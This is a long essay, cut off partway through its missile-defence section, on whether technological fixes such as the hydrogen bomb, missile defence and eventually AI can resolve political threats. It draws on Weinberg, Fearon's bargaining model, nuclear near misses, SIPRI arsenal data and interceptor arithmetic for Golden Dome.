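# Can Technology Resolve Political Threats? Nuclear Arms, Climate Change, Border Disputes and the Promise of Advanced AI

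## What a technological fix is, and why states fight

Some people who expect artificial intelligence to surpass human ability also expect it to remove other existential threats (dangers that could end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects), especially nuclear war. Others reply that nuclear war is a political threat, which persists because states have conflicting aims and cannot trust one another, not because they lack a technology. Both positions predate AI. In the 1960s, American scientists who had worked on reactors and weapons argued over whether engineering could deal with the danger of war, and their terms are still useful.

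### Removing a problem and easing it

Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, coined the phrase "technological fix" in 1965. In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) defined it as something that either eliminates a social problem without requiring any change in people's attitudes or alters the problem enough to make it easier to resolve.

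A technological fix that removes a problem leaves nothing for politics to do. If the fix only eases the problem, a political solution becomes more likely but is still needed, so anyone who proposes such a fix still has to explain how that solution would come about.

Weinberg favoured technological fixes because they require persuading fewer people. Social problems exist because many individuals behave in ways that harm society, and changing their behaviour is slow. A technical project needs few decisions. Once President Roosevelt had chosen to pursue atomic energy, for example, organising the Manhattan Project was comparatively simple. Weinberg's favourite new example was the intrauterine device, because users need motivation only once, rather than every day as with the contraceptive pill. He also called the hydrogen bomb the nearest thing to a quick fix for war.

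Some of Weinberg's other ideas show how easily a fix can miss its problem. Johnston (2018), in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*, found letters that Weinberg wrote in August 1965, days after the Watts riots in Los Angeles. Riots seemed to come in hot weather, so he proposed air conditioners for slum housing, at about $40 million for some 150,000 dwellings. He hoped only to make another riot less likely until deeper changes could take hold, which makes this an easing fix. He did not address whether heat had much to do with the rioters' anger over racism and poverty. In early 1967 he suggested to the Department of Defense a wall between North and South Vietnam, then backed away from the idea as "very amateurish" after his peers reacted.

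One proposal did address a conflict between states. Weinberg thought Arab governments would be much less determined to destroy the Jordan River water project if Israel had a desalination plant in reserve, because an attack would then achieve little. He later worked with Lewis Strauss, a former atomic energy official, and with Israeli and Egyptian engineers on a larger plan for nuclear-powered farming and industry. The Johnson administration did not pursue it, so nobody found out whether he was right.

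Weinberg was more cautious about technological fixes than his slogan suggests. In the same 1966 essay he called them "incomplete and metastable", meaning that they hold until something disturbs them enough, and he warned that they tend to replace one social problem with another. He conceded that technology would never replace social engineering, his term for law, education and other ways of changing behaviour, but said it could widen the options and provide more time. An earlier lecture, *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (Weinberg, 1966), borrows a colleague's phrase for this, saying that technology changes "the ground rules of the social games we play".

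Twelve years later, in *Beyond the Technological Fix*, Weinberg (1978) discussed spoiling nuclear fuel so that it would be hard to use in bombs, for instance by mixing it with a highly radioactive contaminant. He thought such methods were quite likely to stop theft by groups smaller than a state. He judged them important but insufficient against proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries, and said that people would also have to invent political and institutional mechanisms. This difference makes sense because a government, unlike a thief, can build its own plant instead of taking spoiled fuel.

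He still did not accept that social remedies were safer. He argued that they also have side effects, and pointed to the suffering that followed Marxist revolutions. By the 1990s, according to Johnston, he was again crediting the hydrogen bomb, this time for how the Cold War ended.

### Problems with no technical solution

Jerome Wiesner, who had been President Kennedy's science adviser, and Herbert York, who had been chief scientist at the Pentagon, knew the weapons better than Weinberg and had reached a gloomier conclusion before he wrote. In *National Security and the Nuclear Test Ban*, Wiesner and York (1964) observed that American military power had grown steadily since shortly after the Second World War while American security had shrunk. A Soviet attack could have caused millions of American casualties in the early 1950s, tens of millions by the later 1950s, and about 100 million by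 1964. The Soviet Union faced the same problem, but worse. In their professional judgment, the dilemma "has no technical solution", and great powers that looked for one in science and technology alone would make matters worse.

Their reasoning rested partly on how many attackers the defenders must stop. In the Battle of Britain, the defenders won by stopping about one attacker in ten, because bombers and crews that survived an average of ten trips could not deliver enough explosive to break the country. With thermonuclear missiles, an attacker can aim ten at each important target, and only one has to get through to destroy it.

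The designers of a defence must know something about the opponent's weapons before they can start, and the opponent then adapts those weapons to what the defence can do. Nike-Zeus, an American system for shooting down incoming warheads, began as a plan to hit them one at a time. Decoys and rockets with several warheads made that plan unworkable before the system was in service.

People who quote the "no technical solution" line tend to leave out the optimism that follows it. Wiesner and York regarded the partial test ban of 1963 as a first step, and thought that the policing and inspection procedures of a comprehensive ban could build enough mutual confidence for disarmament. Inspection requires instruments, so while they denied that technology could remove the threat, they left room for it to ease the threat by supporting an agreement.

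The ecologist Garrett Hardin generalized their judgment in *Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). He defined a technical solution as one that requires a change only in the techniques of the natural sciences, with little or no change in human values or morality. That is close to what Weinberg meant by eliminating a problem. Hardin used tick-tack-toe to show that some problems have no technical solution. Nobody can win against an opponent who fully understands the game, and better equipment does not change that. A player could win only by abandoning the game, for example by hitting the opponent over the head.

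Hardin set aside whether Wiesner and York were right about the arms race. His own example of a problem with no technical solution was population growth, for which Weinberg had proposed the intrauterine device two years earlier. The two could disagree because Hardin asked how people could escape the evils of overpopulation without giving up any privilege they enjoyed, while Weinberg asked how to reduce the willpower that birth control takes. So one cannot tell from a problem's subject matter alone whether it has a technical solution. Anyone who claims that nuclear war has none needs to explain, as specifically as one can for tick-tack-toe, what the opponent does to cancel the invention.

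### Which problems yield

Daniel Sarewitz of Arizona State University and Richard Nelson of Columbia University tried to work out in advance where fixes succeed. In *Three rules for technological fixes* (2008) they compared childhood vaccination, where research has been very productive, with the teaching of reading, where it has been much less so. Their rules run as follows:

1. The technology must itself embody most of the link between cause and effect. A vaccine does this, since the injection works in nearly any clinic, whoever gives it.
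2. People must be able to judge the results by criteria that few of them dispute.
3. Research is most likely to be decisive when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists.

War looks like a poor candidate for a technological fix by these rules. The effect of a weapon or a sensor on peace depends on how another government responds to it, so the device itself determines little of the outcome. Success is also hard to recognise, because a year without nuclear war looks the same whether a technology prevented one or nobody intended one. Johnston recounts a related criticism of Weinberg that the sociologists Eugene Burns and Kenneth Studer made in the 1970s. They argued that safer cars and polio vaccine are sensible fixes because they fit values that people already hold.

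The economics writer Noah Smith thinks critics of technological fixes have a bad record. In *Tech can fix most of our problems (if we let it)*, Smith (2025) recalled that early in the Covid pandemic many people, including him, put their hopes in distancing, masks and contact tracing. He wrote that these measures slowed the virus but didn't eliminate it anywhere, and that vaccines provided the lasting solution. He makes the same case for clean energy, which China sells to the world out of self-interest.

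This is a fair reply to anyone who treats "we can't just tech our way out" as self-evident. But no government wanted the virus to spread. Smith's one example with a real opponent is online disinformation. He cites an experiment with 2,190 Americans in which talking to an AI reduced belief in a chosen conspiracy theory by 20 percent on average. He hedges here because nobody yet knows whether such remedies work at scale, especially if people also use AI to produce more disinformation.

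### Why costly wars happen at all

Political science has a fairly exact account of what the opponent does in the case of war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, points out that both sides lose lives and money by fighting, and know this beforehand. Whatever settlement the war produces, both would have done better to agree on it at the start. An explanation of war therefore has to show why the two sides failed to reach a deal, not only that a government badly wanted something or that no world authority stood in its way.

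Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 100. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and war would cost each side 15. War is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 15 = 45 to A, and 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25 to B. Both sides would therefore prefer any split that gives A between 45 and 75 to fighting. This interval is called the bargaining range, and its width, 30, is the sum of the two war costs. A bargaining range exists as long as war costs something, the prize can be divided and the sides agree on the odds, even when one side is much stronger.

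The range can disappear if A and B disagree about the odds. Suppose A puts its own chance of winning at 0.8, but B puts A's chance at 0.4. A demands at least 0.8 × 100 − 15 = 65. B expects 0.6 × 100 − 15 = 45 from fighting, so it concedes at most 55, and no split satisfies both.

The reason is that the gap between the two estimates (0.4), multiplied by the value of the prize, comes to 40, which is more than the combined cost of war. Written this way, the example gives three means of getting the range back, and an invention might plausibly supply any of them:

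- **Raise the cost of war.** Above 20 a side, the range reopens.
- **Lower the stakes.** If the prize is worth only 50, A demands at least 25 and B concedes up to 35. Weinberg's desalination plant was an attempt at this.
- **Bring the estimates together.** If both sides learn the true odds, the original range returns.

The last of these is difficult even if A and B can compare notes, Fearon argues, because each holds *private information*, things it knows about its own strength or resolve and has reason to hide or misstate. A government that convinces its rival of its strength gets a better deal, so weak governments make the same boasts as strong ones and rivals discount them. Proving its strength can also backfire, because a state that reveals the secret weapon behind its confidence helps the other side counter it. Fearon concludes that states may be unable to show who is stronger or more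 determined without creating a real risk of war.

A *commitment problem* can cause war even when both sides know everything. It arises when one side will later gain by breaking a deal and cannot credibly promise to keep it. Suppose the original numbers hold today, but A is growing stronger and would win a war next year with probability 0.9. Suppose too that a war today would settle the matter for good, while a peaceful deal could be challenged next year, and that only the final division counts. Fighting now is worth 25 to B. A would gladly promise B a permanent 30, because keeping 70 is far better than the 45 A expects from war today. But next year A would expect 75 from war, so it would have reason to break the deal and leave B with 25 at best. B can foresee this, so it has reason to attack now. Fearon argues that preventive war comes from this inability to commit, not from a shift in power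 alone.

The remaining obstacle is *issue indivisibility*, where the sides cannot, or feel they cannot, divide the disputed thing or compensate for it. If A and B contest a throne that only one prince can occupy, A gets either 0 or 100, and neither number lies between 45 and 75. Fearon finds this obstacle less convincing, because the winner could pay the loser or concede some other issue, or the two could take turns or draw lots. A lottery that gives A the throne with probability 0.6 is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, and both would prefer that to war. (If the loser of the lottery can still fight, the problem is again that nobody can enforce the agreement.) Fearon suspects that when an issue really is indivisible, domestic politics made it so. This limits what technology can do, because a surveyor can divide land to the centimetre but cannot change the public's reasons for rejecting the border.

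Fearon deals with rational states that act as single units. He leaves out irrational leaders and leaders who benefit from a war while others bear its burdens, though he thinks the second group is very important in practice. A technology that removed every obstacle on his list could still fail to stop either kind of leader from going to war.

*Causes of War* (Slantchev, 2005) adds the costs of peace to the list. In the example above, if A and B together had to spend more than 30 on arms to keep the peace, no split would leave both better off than fighting. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke, 1999) contends that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular crisis ended in fighting is like explaining why a coin came up heads. If that is right, a technology can change the odds of war without leaving much evidence of it in any single case.

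### Arms races and free riders

States can also make one another less safe without bargaining over anything. In a *security dilemma*, the steps one state takes for its own safety threaten others, which respond in kind. Even shelters, which look harmless, can have this effect. A country whose people are underground has less to fear from retaliation, so its rivals may suspect that it plans to strike first. Weinberg thought sound shelters would steady the nuclear balance by deterring irresponsible leaders, but Wiesner and York had already argued that Soviet planners would have to treat a mass American shelter programme as a sign of a coming first strike, and that American planners would be remiss not to view Soviet shelters the same way.

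Fearon points out that the security dilemma does not explain war on its own, since two frightened neighbours could still strike a bargain. But the dilemma can contribute to an arms race, which adds to what Slantchev calls the costs of peace.

*Free riding* means leaving others to do or pay for something that benefits everyone, and it requires no fear. Hardin's example is a pasture open to all, where a herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds but shares the damage from overgrazing with the other herdsmen. Suppose there are ten herdsmen, and an extra animal earns its owner 1 and does damage worth 2. The owner gains 1 and bears 0.2 of the damage, so he adds the animal. The other nine reason the same way, so each man gains 1 and loses 2. Hardin saw the same calculation in pollution, where each polluter's share of the harm is smaller than the cost of cleaning up.

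Here an invention can sometimes solve the whole problem. *The Hidden Risks of Energy Innovation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes traditional climate talks as a contest in which each country tries to push the burden of cutting emissions onto the others. It also sets out the hope that technology would avoid this contest by making clean energy cheaper than dirty fuel, so that every country would want it for its own sake and there would be no burden left to share. That would fully meet the first half of Weinberg's account of a fix, because it would work without countries having to trust each other.

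A technological fix is harder when a rival fears attack. A technology can overcome private information only if it reveals strength or resolve in a form the other side believes, without making the state that reveals it easier to beat. It can overcome a commitment problem only if it exposes a broken promise early enough for the other side to respond, or removes the benefit of breaking one. A defence can escape the security dilemma only if it is useless for attack and looks that way to the other side's planners. These are separate engineering tasks, and progress on one can set back another. For example, a sensor that proves where an army is also helps the enemy target it. Judging the hydrogen bomb, missile defence, monitors, maps and eventually AI therefore requires identifying which obstacle each technology affected and whether that obstacle was the one keeping the two sides from a deal.

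## The hydrogen bomb as a means of keeping peace

In August 1965 Weinberg wrote to Emmanuel Mesthene, who ran a Harvard programme on technology and society, to explain why he counted nuclear weapons among his cheap technological fixes. Before the hydrogen bomb, he wrote, most people thought that ending war would require changing human nature. He argued that the bomb offered another solution by exploiting "the crassest notion of self-preservation". Johnston found the letter in Weinberg's papers.

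In a lecture the following April, Weinberg explained that he meant the self-preservation of the leaders themselves. He said a leader who orders a launch has perhaps a 50 percent chance of dying as a result, and his family may die with him. This makes the argument stronger than it first looks, because it covers the self-interested leaders whom Fearon's model leaves out. Leaders who send others to fight over a province often survive even if they lose it, but a leader who starts a thermonuclear war can't count on surviving. The bomb can also deter leaders who don't trust or even tolerate each other, as long as they want to live and believe that the other side can hit back.

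### What retaliation does to the bargain

In the earlier example, A and B could not agree how to divide a prize worth 100 because A put its own chance of winning at 0.8 while B put A's chance at 0.4. If both sides have hydrogen bombs and war costs each of them 1,000 instead of 15, A expects 0.8 × 100 − 1,000 = −920 from fighting, so it would rather have none of the prize than go to war. The same is true of B, so every split from 0 to 100 now lies inside the bargaining range.

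This holds whatever the two sides' estimates are. Two probabilities can differ by at most 1, so once the combined losses from war exceed the value of the prize, even extreme overconfidence cannot rule out a deal.

The bomb also removes the reason for preventive war. In the example of the commitment problem, B had reason to attack a rising A because war today was worth 25 to B, and B could expect no more than that later. With hydrogen bombs, war today is worth 40 − 1,000 = −960 to B, so B does better by giving way. In theory, then, the bomb overcomes both private information and the commitment problem without requiring either side to reveal secrets or keep promises.

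All of this assumes that whoever starts the war suffers the loss of 1,000. That requires the attacked state to have *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. States get it by putting missiles where an attacker cannot find or destroy them all, such as in submarines, on mobile launchers or in hardened silos. A defence that could stop the surviving missiles would remove this capability.

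Without second-strike capability, the bomb gives each side a reason to shoot first. Suppose that being attacked costs 1,000 but striking first costs only 200, because most of the victim's weapons never leave the ground. If A thinks B will attack with probability p, waiting costs A 1,000 × p on average, so A should strike once p passes 0.2. B can do the same sum, and each side's fear feeds the other's. If both sides hide their weapons well, striking first might cost 950, and A would have to be more than 95 percent sure of an attack before it made sense to pre-empt one. (These numbers are invented, but the comparison holds for any similar ones.)

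Weinberg called the peace kept by the bomb metastable in the short term because the aggressor still had such an advantage. He proposed civil defence as a remedy, which Wiesner and York distrusted.

If both sides prefer every possible split to war, the model does not determine which split they will reach, even if their weapons are perfectly secure. A government can't easily threaten to start a war that would kill its own population, at least not over a small stake. But it can take steps that might escalate beyond its control and wait for the other side to back down. The economist Thomas Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". If nuclear bargaining works this way, it requires some real risk of a war that neither side wants.

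### Is the long peace more than luck?

The obvious evidence that the bomb keeps peace is that the great powers have not fought a third world war. American and Chinese troops did fight each other in Korea, but China did not yet have nuclear weapons. A long quiet period can also happen by chance, especially when a few enormous wars account for most of the deaths. The median interstate war since 1823 killed about 7,900 people in battle, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million.

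In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), which restates work he published in 2018, Clauset used simulations to test whether luck could explain the scarcity of large wars since 1945. He kept the starting dates of the 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003 and gave each war a size drawn at random from the 95 real ones, so the likely size of a war did not change in 1945. The real record has only five large wars, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, in the 64 years from 1940 to 2003. But 62 percent of the simulated histories contained a stretch at least that long with five or fewer. Clauset estimated that the post-war pattern would have to last about another century before anyone could distinguish it from luck by conventional statistical standards.

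That 62 percent is the chance of a quiet stretch anywhere in the record. Someone who credits the bomb with keeping the peace has a reason to pick the 1940s in advance, and the chance that one particular period would be so quiet is lower. If large wars arrived at a constant rate (there were 24 in 181 years), we would expect eight or nine in 64 years, and five or fewer about 15 percent of the time. This fits the luck hypothesis less well, but it is far from enough to reject it.

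Other statisticians do find a change in the distribution of war sizes. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, searched for the dates of any shifts without suggesting dates beforehand. After testing their method on artificial data, they found breaks around 1910 and 1950 in the real record, which also included civil wars. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modelled the full range of interstate war sizes instead of only the largest, and also found 1950 to be the most likely turning point. A newer algorithm, *Pi-Change* (2026), put the breaks at 1913 and 1946, but this is weaker support because the algorithm was set to favour dates near 1914 and 1939.

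Even if large wars became less frequent after the Second World War, it is hard to credit the hydrogen bomb. The United States did not test one until November 1952, and its first submarine with Polaris missiles went on patrol only in 1960. The timing doesn't rule out nuclear weapons as a cause, because the estimated dates of the change are uncertain by some years and fission bombs already existed. But the late 1940s also brought the United Nations, new alliances and the occupation of Germany and Japan. The change may also have been a return to normal. Clauset's counts imply nine large wars in the 91 years before 1914, or about one every ten years, compared with one every 12.8 years after 1945.

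These studies also test deterrence only crudely, because most wars involve no nuclear powers. Clauset notes that peace among mainly European powers may have coincided with more war in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, leaving the world total about the same. He said in an interview for Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile* that detecting a change might take less than a century with a model that included who fought, where and why.

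A more direct test compares pairs of states with and without nuclear weapons. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) found that disputes and wars were more likely when only one state in a pair had nuclear weapons, but that there seemed to be an enormous pacifying effect when both did. *A replicated study on nuclear proliferation shows the critical necessity of reviewing accepted results* (Bell and Miller, 2013) traced much of that effect to a computational error, which had inflated it by a factor of several million. Their later analysis, *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars than other pairs.

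Few pairs of states have nuclear weapons on both sides, and wars are rare, so even a strong effect of the bomb could be hard to detect. A finding of "not significantly less likely" therefore does not show that the bomb has no effect. The result also depends on which pairs the analyst chooses and how the analyst adjusts for differences between them. The record does not prove that deterrence works or that it fails.

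### Two near misses

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the US Navy located the Soviet submarine B-59 in the Atlantic and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear-armed torpedo. Washington had told Moscow what the charges meant, but the explanation apparently never reached the crew. The submarine's batteries were running down, the heat inside was extreme, and the officers could not contact Moscow to ask whether war had begun.

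Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board B-59, later recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, concluded that war might have begun and ordered his men to ready the nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and Ivan Maslennikov, the political officer, calmed him down, and the submarine surfaced. In 1997, Arkhipov said the danger came after that, when American aircraft fired past the conning tower and a captain could easily have dived, believing he was under attack. Historians still disagree about how close Savitsky came to firing. But if Orlov was right, much depended on Arkhipov being aboard, and he could just as easily have sailed on one of the brigade's other three submarines.

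The second case began just after midnight on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning satellite system reported that the United States had launched a Minuteman missile, and then four more. Relations between the two countries were very bad because Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner carrying 269 people less than four weeks earlier. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre south of Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real.

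Petrov reported the alarm as false because he expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five, he distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radar showed nothing. He was right. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds. But he later said that he had put the odds of a real attack at about fifty-fifty at the time. Russia's mission to the United Nations maintained in 2006 that one man could not have started or prevented a war, since a decision to retaliate required confirmation from several systems. This is a reasonable objection to the more dramatic versions of the story, but leaders with minutes to decide might not have weighed the missing confirmation as calmly as Petrov did.

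In both cases, the danger was that someone would mistakenly believe a nuclear war had begun. Nobody had decided that such a war was worth fighting. The depth charges and the satellite alarm both raised p in the calculation above. Early-warning systems can make this problem worse, because they are partly meant to let leaders launch missiles before the enemy destroys them. A state that worries about its second-strike capability therefore has a reason to act on information that may be wrong.

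Supporters of deterrence can answer that both men hesitated partly because they knew what a mistake would mean. This is probably true, and it suggests that the bomb makes people careful. But Savitsky still had no radio link, and Petrov still had an unreliable satellite.

### How small risks accumulate

A yearly risk that seems tolerable can add up to a large one over a long period. If the chance of nuclear war is 1 percent every year, the chance of getting through a century without one is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37 percent, which leaves a 63 percent chance of at least one nuclear war. The 1 percent is only an illustration, since nobody knows the true figure. The table gives two other rates, along with the chance of avoiding nuclear war for the 77 years from 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, to 2026.

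| Annual risk (illustrative) | Chance of nuclear war within 100 years | Chance of 77 years without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 93% |
| 1% | 63% | 46% |
| 5% | 99% | 2% |

As the last column shows, the peace so far is strong evidence against a steady risk of 5 percent a year. But it does little to distinguish a risk of 1 percent from one of 0.1 percent, though the two imply very different futures. With a 1 percent risk, the chance of peace lasting this long is still nearly half, so the peace only about doubles the odds of 0.1 percent relative to 1 percent.

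The calculation assumes that the risk is the same every year, which is surely false. The risk was higher in October 1962 than in an ordinary month, and hotlines or better warning systems can reduce it. If the annual risk started at 1 percent and shrank by a twentieth each year, the chance of nuclear war ever happening would be only about 18 percent. For the bomb to keep the peace indefinitely, something has to keep reducing the annual risk.

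### Fighting below the nuclear threshold

The bomb may also make smaller wars easier to start. The political scientist Glenn Snyder described this idea, now called the *stability-instability paradox*, in 1965. If both sides are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, each can use conventional force with less fear that the fighting will become nuclear. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, presents a formal model in which each side's incentive to strike first depends on the other's second-strike capability and on what each expects the other to do. In the model, conventional war is much less likely when a side has an incentive to strike first. The submarines and silos that make a nuclear first strike pointless would therefore also make a conventional attack safer to launch.

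India and Pakistan have fought repeatedly since both carried out nuclear tests in 1998. They fought a war in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999. On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed militants backed by Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May, India fired missiles at sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. The two countries fought with aircraft, drones and missiles for four days, until they agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May.

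The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which tracks the world's arsenals, reported in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that India had attacked air and missile bases that probably have nuclear-related roles, and that both sides took steps to avoid escalation. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, said that the conflict challenged the logic of nuclear deterrence. It certainly challenges the idea that nuclear states don't attack each other's territory, but it is consistent with the narrower claim that they avoid all-out war.

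The paradox explains this pattern fairly well, but the choice of targets shows where it could fail. Indian planners may have regarded a strike on an air base as conventional. Pakistani officers, however, could see the loss of bases that might hold part of their nuclear force as the start of an attempt to disarm Pakistan, which has never ruled out using nuclear weapons first. Conventional fighting can thus create fears of a first strike, even though it seemed safe because those fears were absent.

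Governments also cannot assume that a limited war will stay limited. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) tracks annual battle deaths in conflicts between 1946 and 2008. Civil wars tended to become less intense once they had grown very large, but wars between states carried a persistent risk of further escalation. The study had only 18 interstate conflicts that lasted more than a year, and annual figures miss what happens over a few days in May. Still, nothing in the results suggests a natural limit to how far interstate wars can escalate.

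### The arsenals in 2026

Nuclear-armed states are again adding usable weapons. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the SIPRI yearbook, estimates that nine countries had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles, roughly 130 more than a year earlier, though part of that increase reflects a revised estimate of Russian forces. 4,012 warheads were deployed with missiles and aircraft, and between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert. The world total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they retired earlier, and new warheads may soon be added faster than old ones are dismantled. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026.

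China's arsenal grew from about 600 warheads to 620 during 2025, and the Pentagon believes China has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields. Kristensen and Korda think China may now keep a small number of warheads deployed, and that combining these with an early-warning system would strengthen its second-strike capability. In deterrence theory this should be reassuring, because a China that is sure it can retaliate has less reason to fire early. But SIPRI reports that American advocates of nuclear weapons cite China's deployments as grounds for adding more of their own, which is the security dilemma again. If China acts on warnings from a new satellite system, it would also repeat the conditions that Petrov faced in the Soviet Union.

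The bomb made war more destructive, probably by enough to make leaders more cautious in a crisis. It did not resolve the dispute between India and Pakistan over Kashmir, or the one between the United States and the Soviet Union over Europe. Weinberg hoped that technology would at least "buy time" for politics. In Europe it may have done so, since political change in Moscow and Eastern Europe ended the Cold War before either side fired a nuclear weapon. But Russia and the United States still hold about 83 percent of the world's usable warheads, and each keeps some of them ready to launch within minutes, so a false alarm could still start a war that neither government wants.

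## Missile defence from the Strategic Defense Initiative to Golden Dome

In March 1983, President Ronald Reagan proposed a defence that would destroy missiles in flight. It would protect a country even from an accidental launch, without requiring it to trust an enemy. Reagan hoped to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete", which in Weinberg's terms would remove the problem instead of easing it.

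Critics soon nicknamed the resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), "Star Wars". According to the Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century*, SDI's planners wanted several layers of interceptors, so a missile that escaped one layer would meet another.

By 1990 the leading design was Brilliant Pebbles, a swarm of small satellites that would each spot a rising missile and ram it. The first phase was to include 4,600 of them (Stein, Lewis and Lair, *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, 2026). President George H. W. Bush cut SDI back to a defence against limited strikes (Reason, *Trump's 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense Could Cost $3.6 Trillion*, 2025). The Clinton administration cancelled Brilliant Pebbles in 1993, and the United States never deployed an interceptor in orbit.

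### Golden Dome in late 2026

On 27 January 2025, a week into his second term, President Donald Trump ordered a new national missile defence, now called Golden Dome. The system was meant to stop ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles from any adversary, including Russia and China, and would include interceptors in orbit. That May, Trump said it would take about three years to build, cost about $175 billion and be "very close to 100 percent" effective.

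The official timetable is now slower. The Pentagon aims for a first working capability by the summer of 2028 and completion in 2035, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). Aviation Week's *Key Focus For First Golden Dome Rollout* (2026) reports that the first phase also has a narrower focus, deterring a strike meant to kill American leaders and a limited attack by a rogue state.

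Golden Dome's tests so far have mostly been of software. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the first large tests checked the command system and the links between sensors and weapons. The programme's deputy director said the command system "passed with flying colors", but the Pentagon has released few details. Twelve companies have contracts worth up to $3.2 billion for orbital interceptors. *Gen. Guetlein* (Edwards, 2026) reports that all twelve had passed the first of four milestones by August, and the Space Force plans flight demonstrations in 2027.

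Funding is less certain. Congress provided nearly $25 billion in 2025, and the programme office has committed all of it. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon asked for $17.1 billion through a one-time budget bill and only $398 million through the ordinary budget. Senate appropriators objected to this method and proposed adding $9.4 billion to the ordinary budget instead. General Michael Guetlein, who directs Golden Dome, warned in August that the dispute put the whole programme at risk.

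### Catching a missile while its engines burn

An intercontinental missile's engines burn for three to five minutes (the boost phase). Its warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes (the midcourse phase) and falls through the atmosphere in less than a minute.

The boost phase is attractive to a defender because the exhaust is bright and the missile is a large target that has not yet released its warheads or any decoys. Interceptors on land or at sea are usually too far away to reach the missile in time, which is why designers want to put interceptors in orbit.

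But a satellite in low orbit circles the Earth about every 90 minutes while the planet turns beneath it, so it can't stay over North Korea. Nearly all the interceptors are somewhere else when a missile takes off. Analysts call this the absentee problem.

*Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by an American Physical Society panel of physicists and engineers, shows how little time there is to intercept a missile while its engines are burning. The panel considered the Hwasong-15, a liquid-fuelled North Korean missile that burns for 289 seconds. Detecting the launch would take about 45 seconds, and calculating where to aim would take another 20. An interceptor fired at once could reach a missile about 1,000 kilometres away before the last useful moment, 285 seconds after the missile's launch.

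A circle of that radius covers slightly less than 1 percent of the band between 45° north and 45° south that the interceptors would patrol, so on average only about one interceptor in 115 would be close enough. But 115 would not be enough, because an attacker could launch during a gap in coverage. The panel estimated that the United States would need at least 400 interceptors in orbit to keep at least one in range of a single missile at all times.

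Solid-fuelled missiles are harder to intercept because they burn out sooner. The Hwasong-18 burns for about 170 seconds, which leaves the interceptor 120 seconds of flight instead of 220. Allowing for the time it takes to accelerate, the interceptor can reach only half as far and so covers a quarter of the area. This raises the estimate from 400 interceptors to 1,600.

### A salvo of ten

A constellation sized to stop one missile can't stop ten fired together, because the first missile uses up the only interceptor in range. Other interceptors take about 200 seconds to move into the gap. If ten missiles launch within that time, the defender needs ten interceptors in range at once, which requires roughly ten times as many in orbit. For the Hwasong-18, that means 16,000 interceptors instead of 1,600. The table gives the panel's figures, which assume one shot at each missile.

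| Missile | Time allowed to decide whether to fire | Interceptors in orbit for one missile | For a salvo of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) | none | 400 | 4,000 |
| Hwasong-15 | 30 seconds | 500 | 5,500 |
| Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) | none | 1,600 | 16,000 |
| Hwasong-18 | 30 seconds | 3,600 | 36,000 |

(The single-missile figures are minimums, so the second row does not multiply exactly.)

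These numbers are based on assumptions that favour the defence, namely that every interceptor works and that North Korea uses no countermeasures. They also leave out Alaska and some northern cities. Firing two interceptors at each missile would double the numbers. For comparison, Starlink, the largest satellite constellation, has about 10,500 satellites.

The 30 seconds also matter because a boost-phase defence works best if nobody stops to think, whereas Petrov had time to doubt his satellites in 1983. Stein and his co-authors pointed out that a system that fires 15 seconds after a launch would leave practically no time for a decision and might shoot at a peaceful space rocket. Shooting at a space rocket is a much smaller mistake than launching a nuclear weapon, but it could be a very bad one in a crisis.

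Even a successful hit may destroy the rocket but leave the warhead intact, and the warhead could then come down in China, Russia or Canada.

### Decoys

The United States already has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California that attack warheads in midcourse. These interceptors have more time, but they have to distinguish the warhead from decoys. Space has no air to slow light objects, so a foil balloon travels alongside a warhead at the same speed. The attacker can also put the warhead inside a balloon so that it looks much like the decoys.

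Suppose each missile releases one warhead and nine convincing decoy balloons. A defender who fires two interceptors at each of the ten targets uses 20. Three such missiles would exhaust the American supply of interceptors. Air strips the balloons away during re-entry, but by then the defender has only seconds left to hit the warhead.

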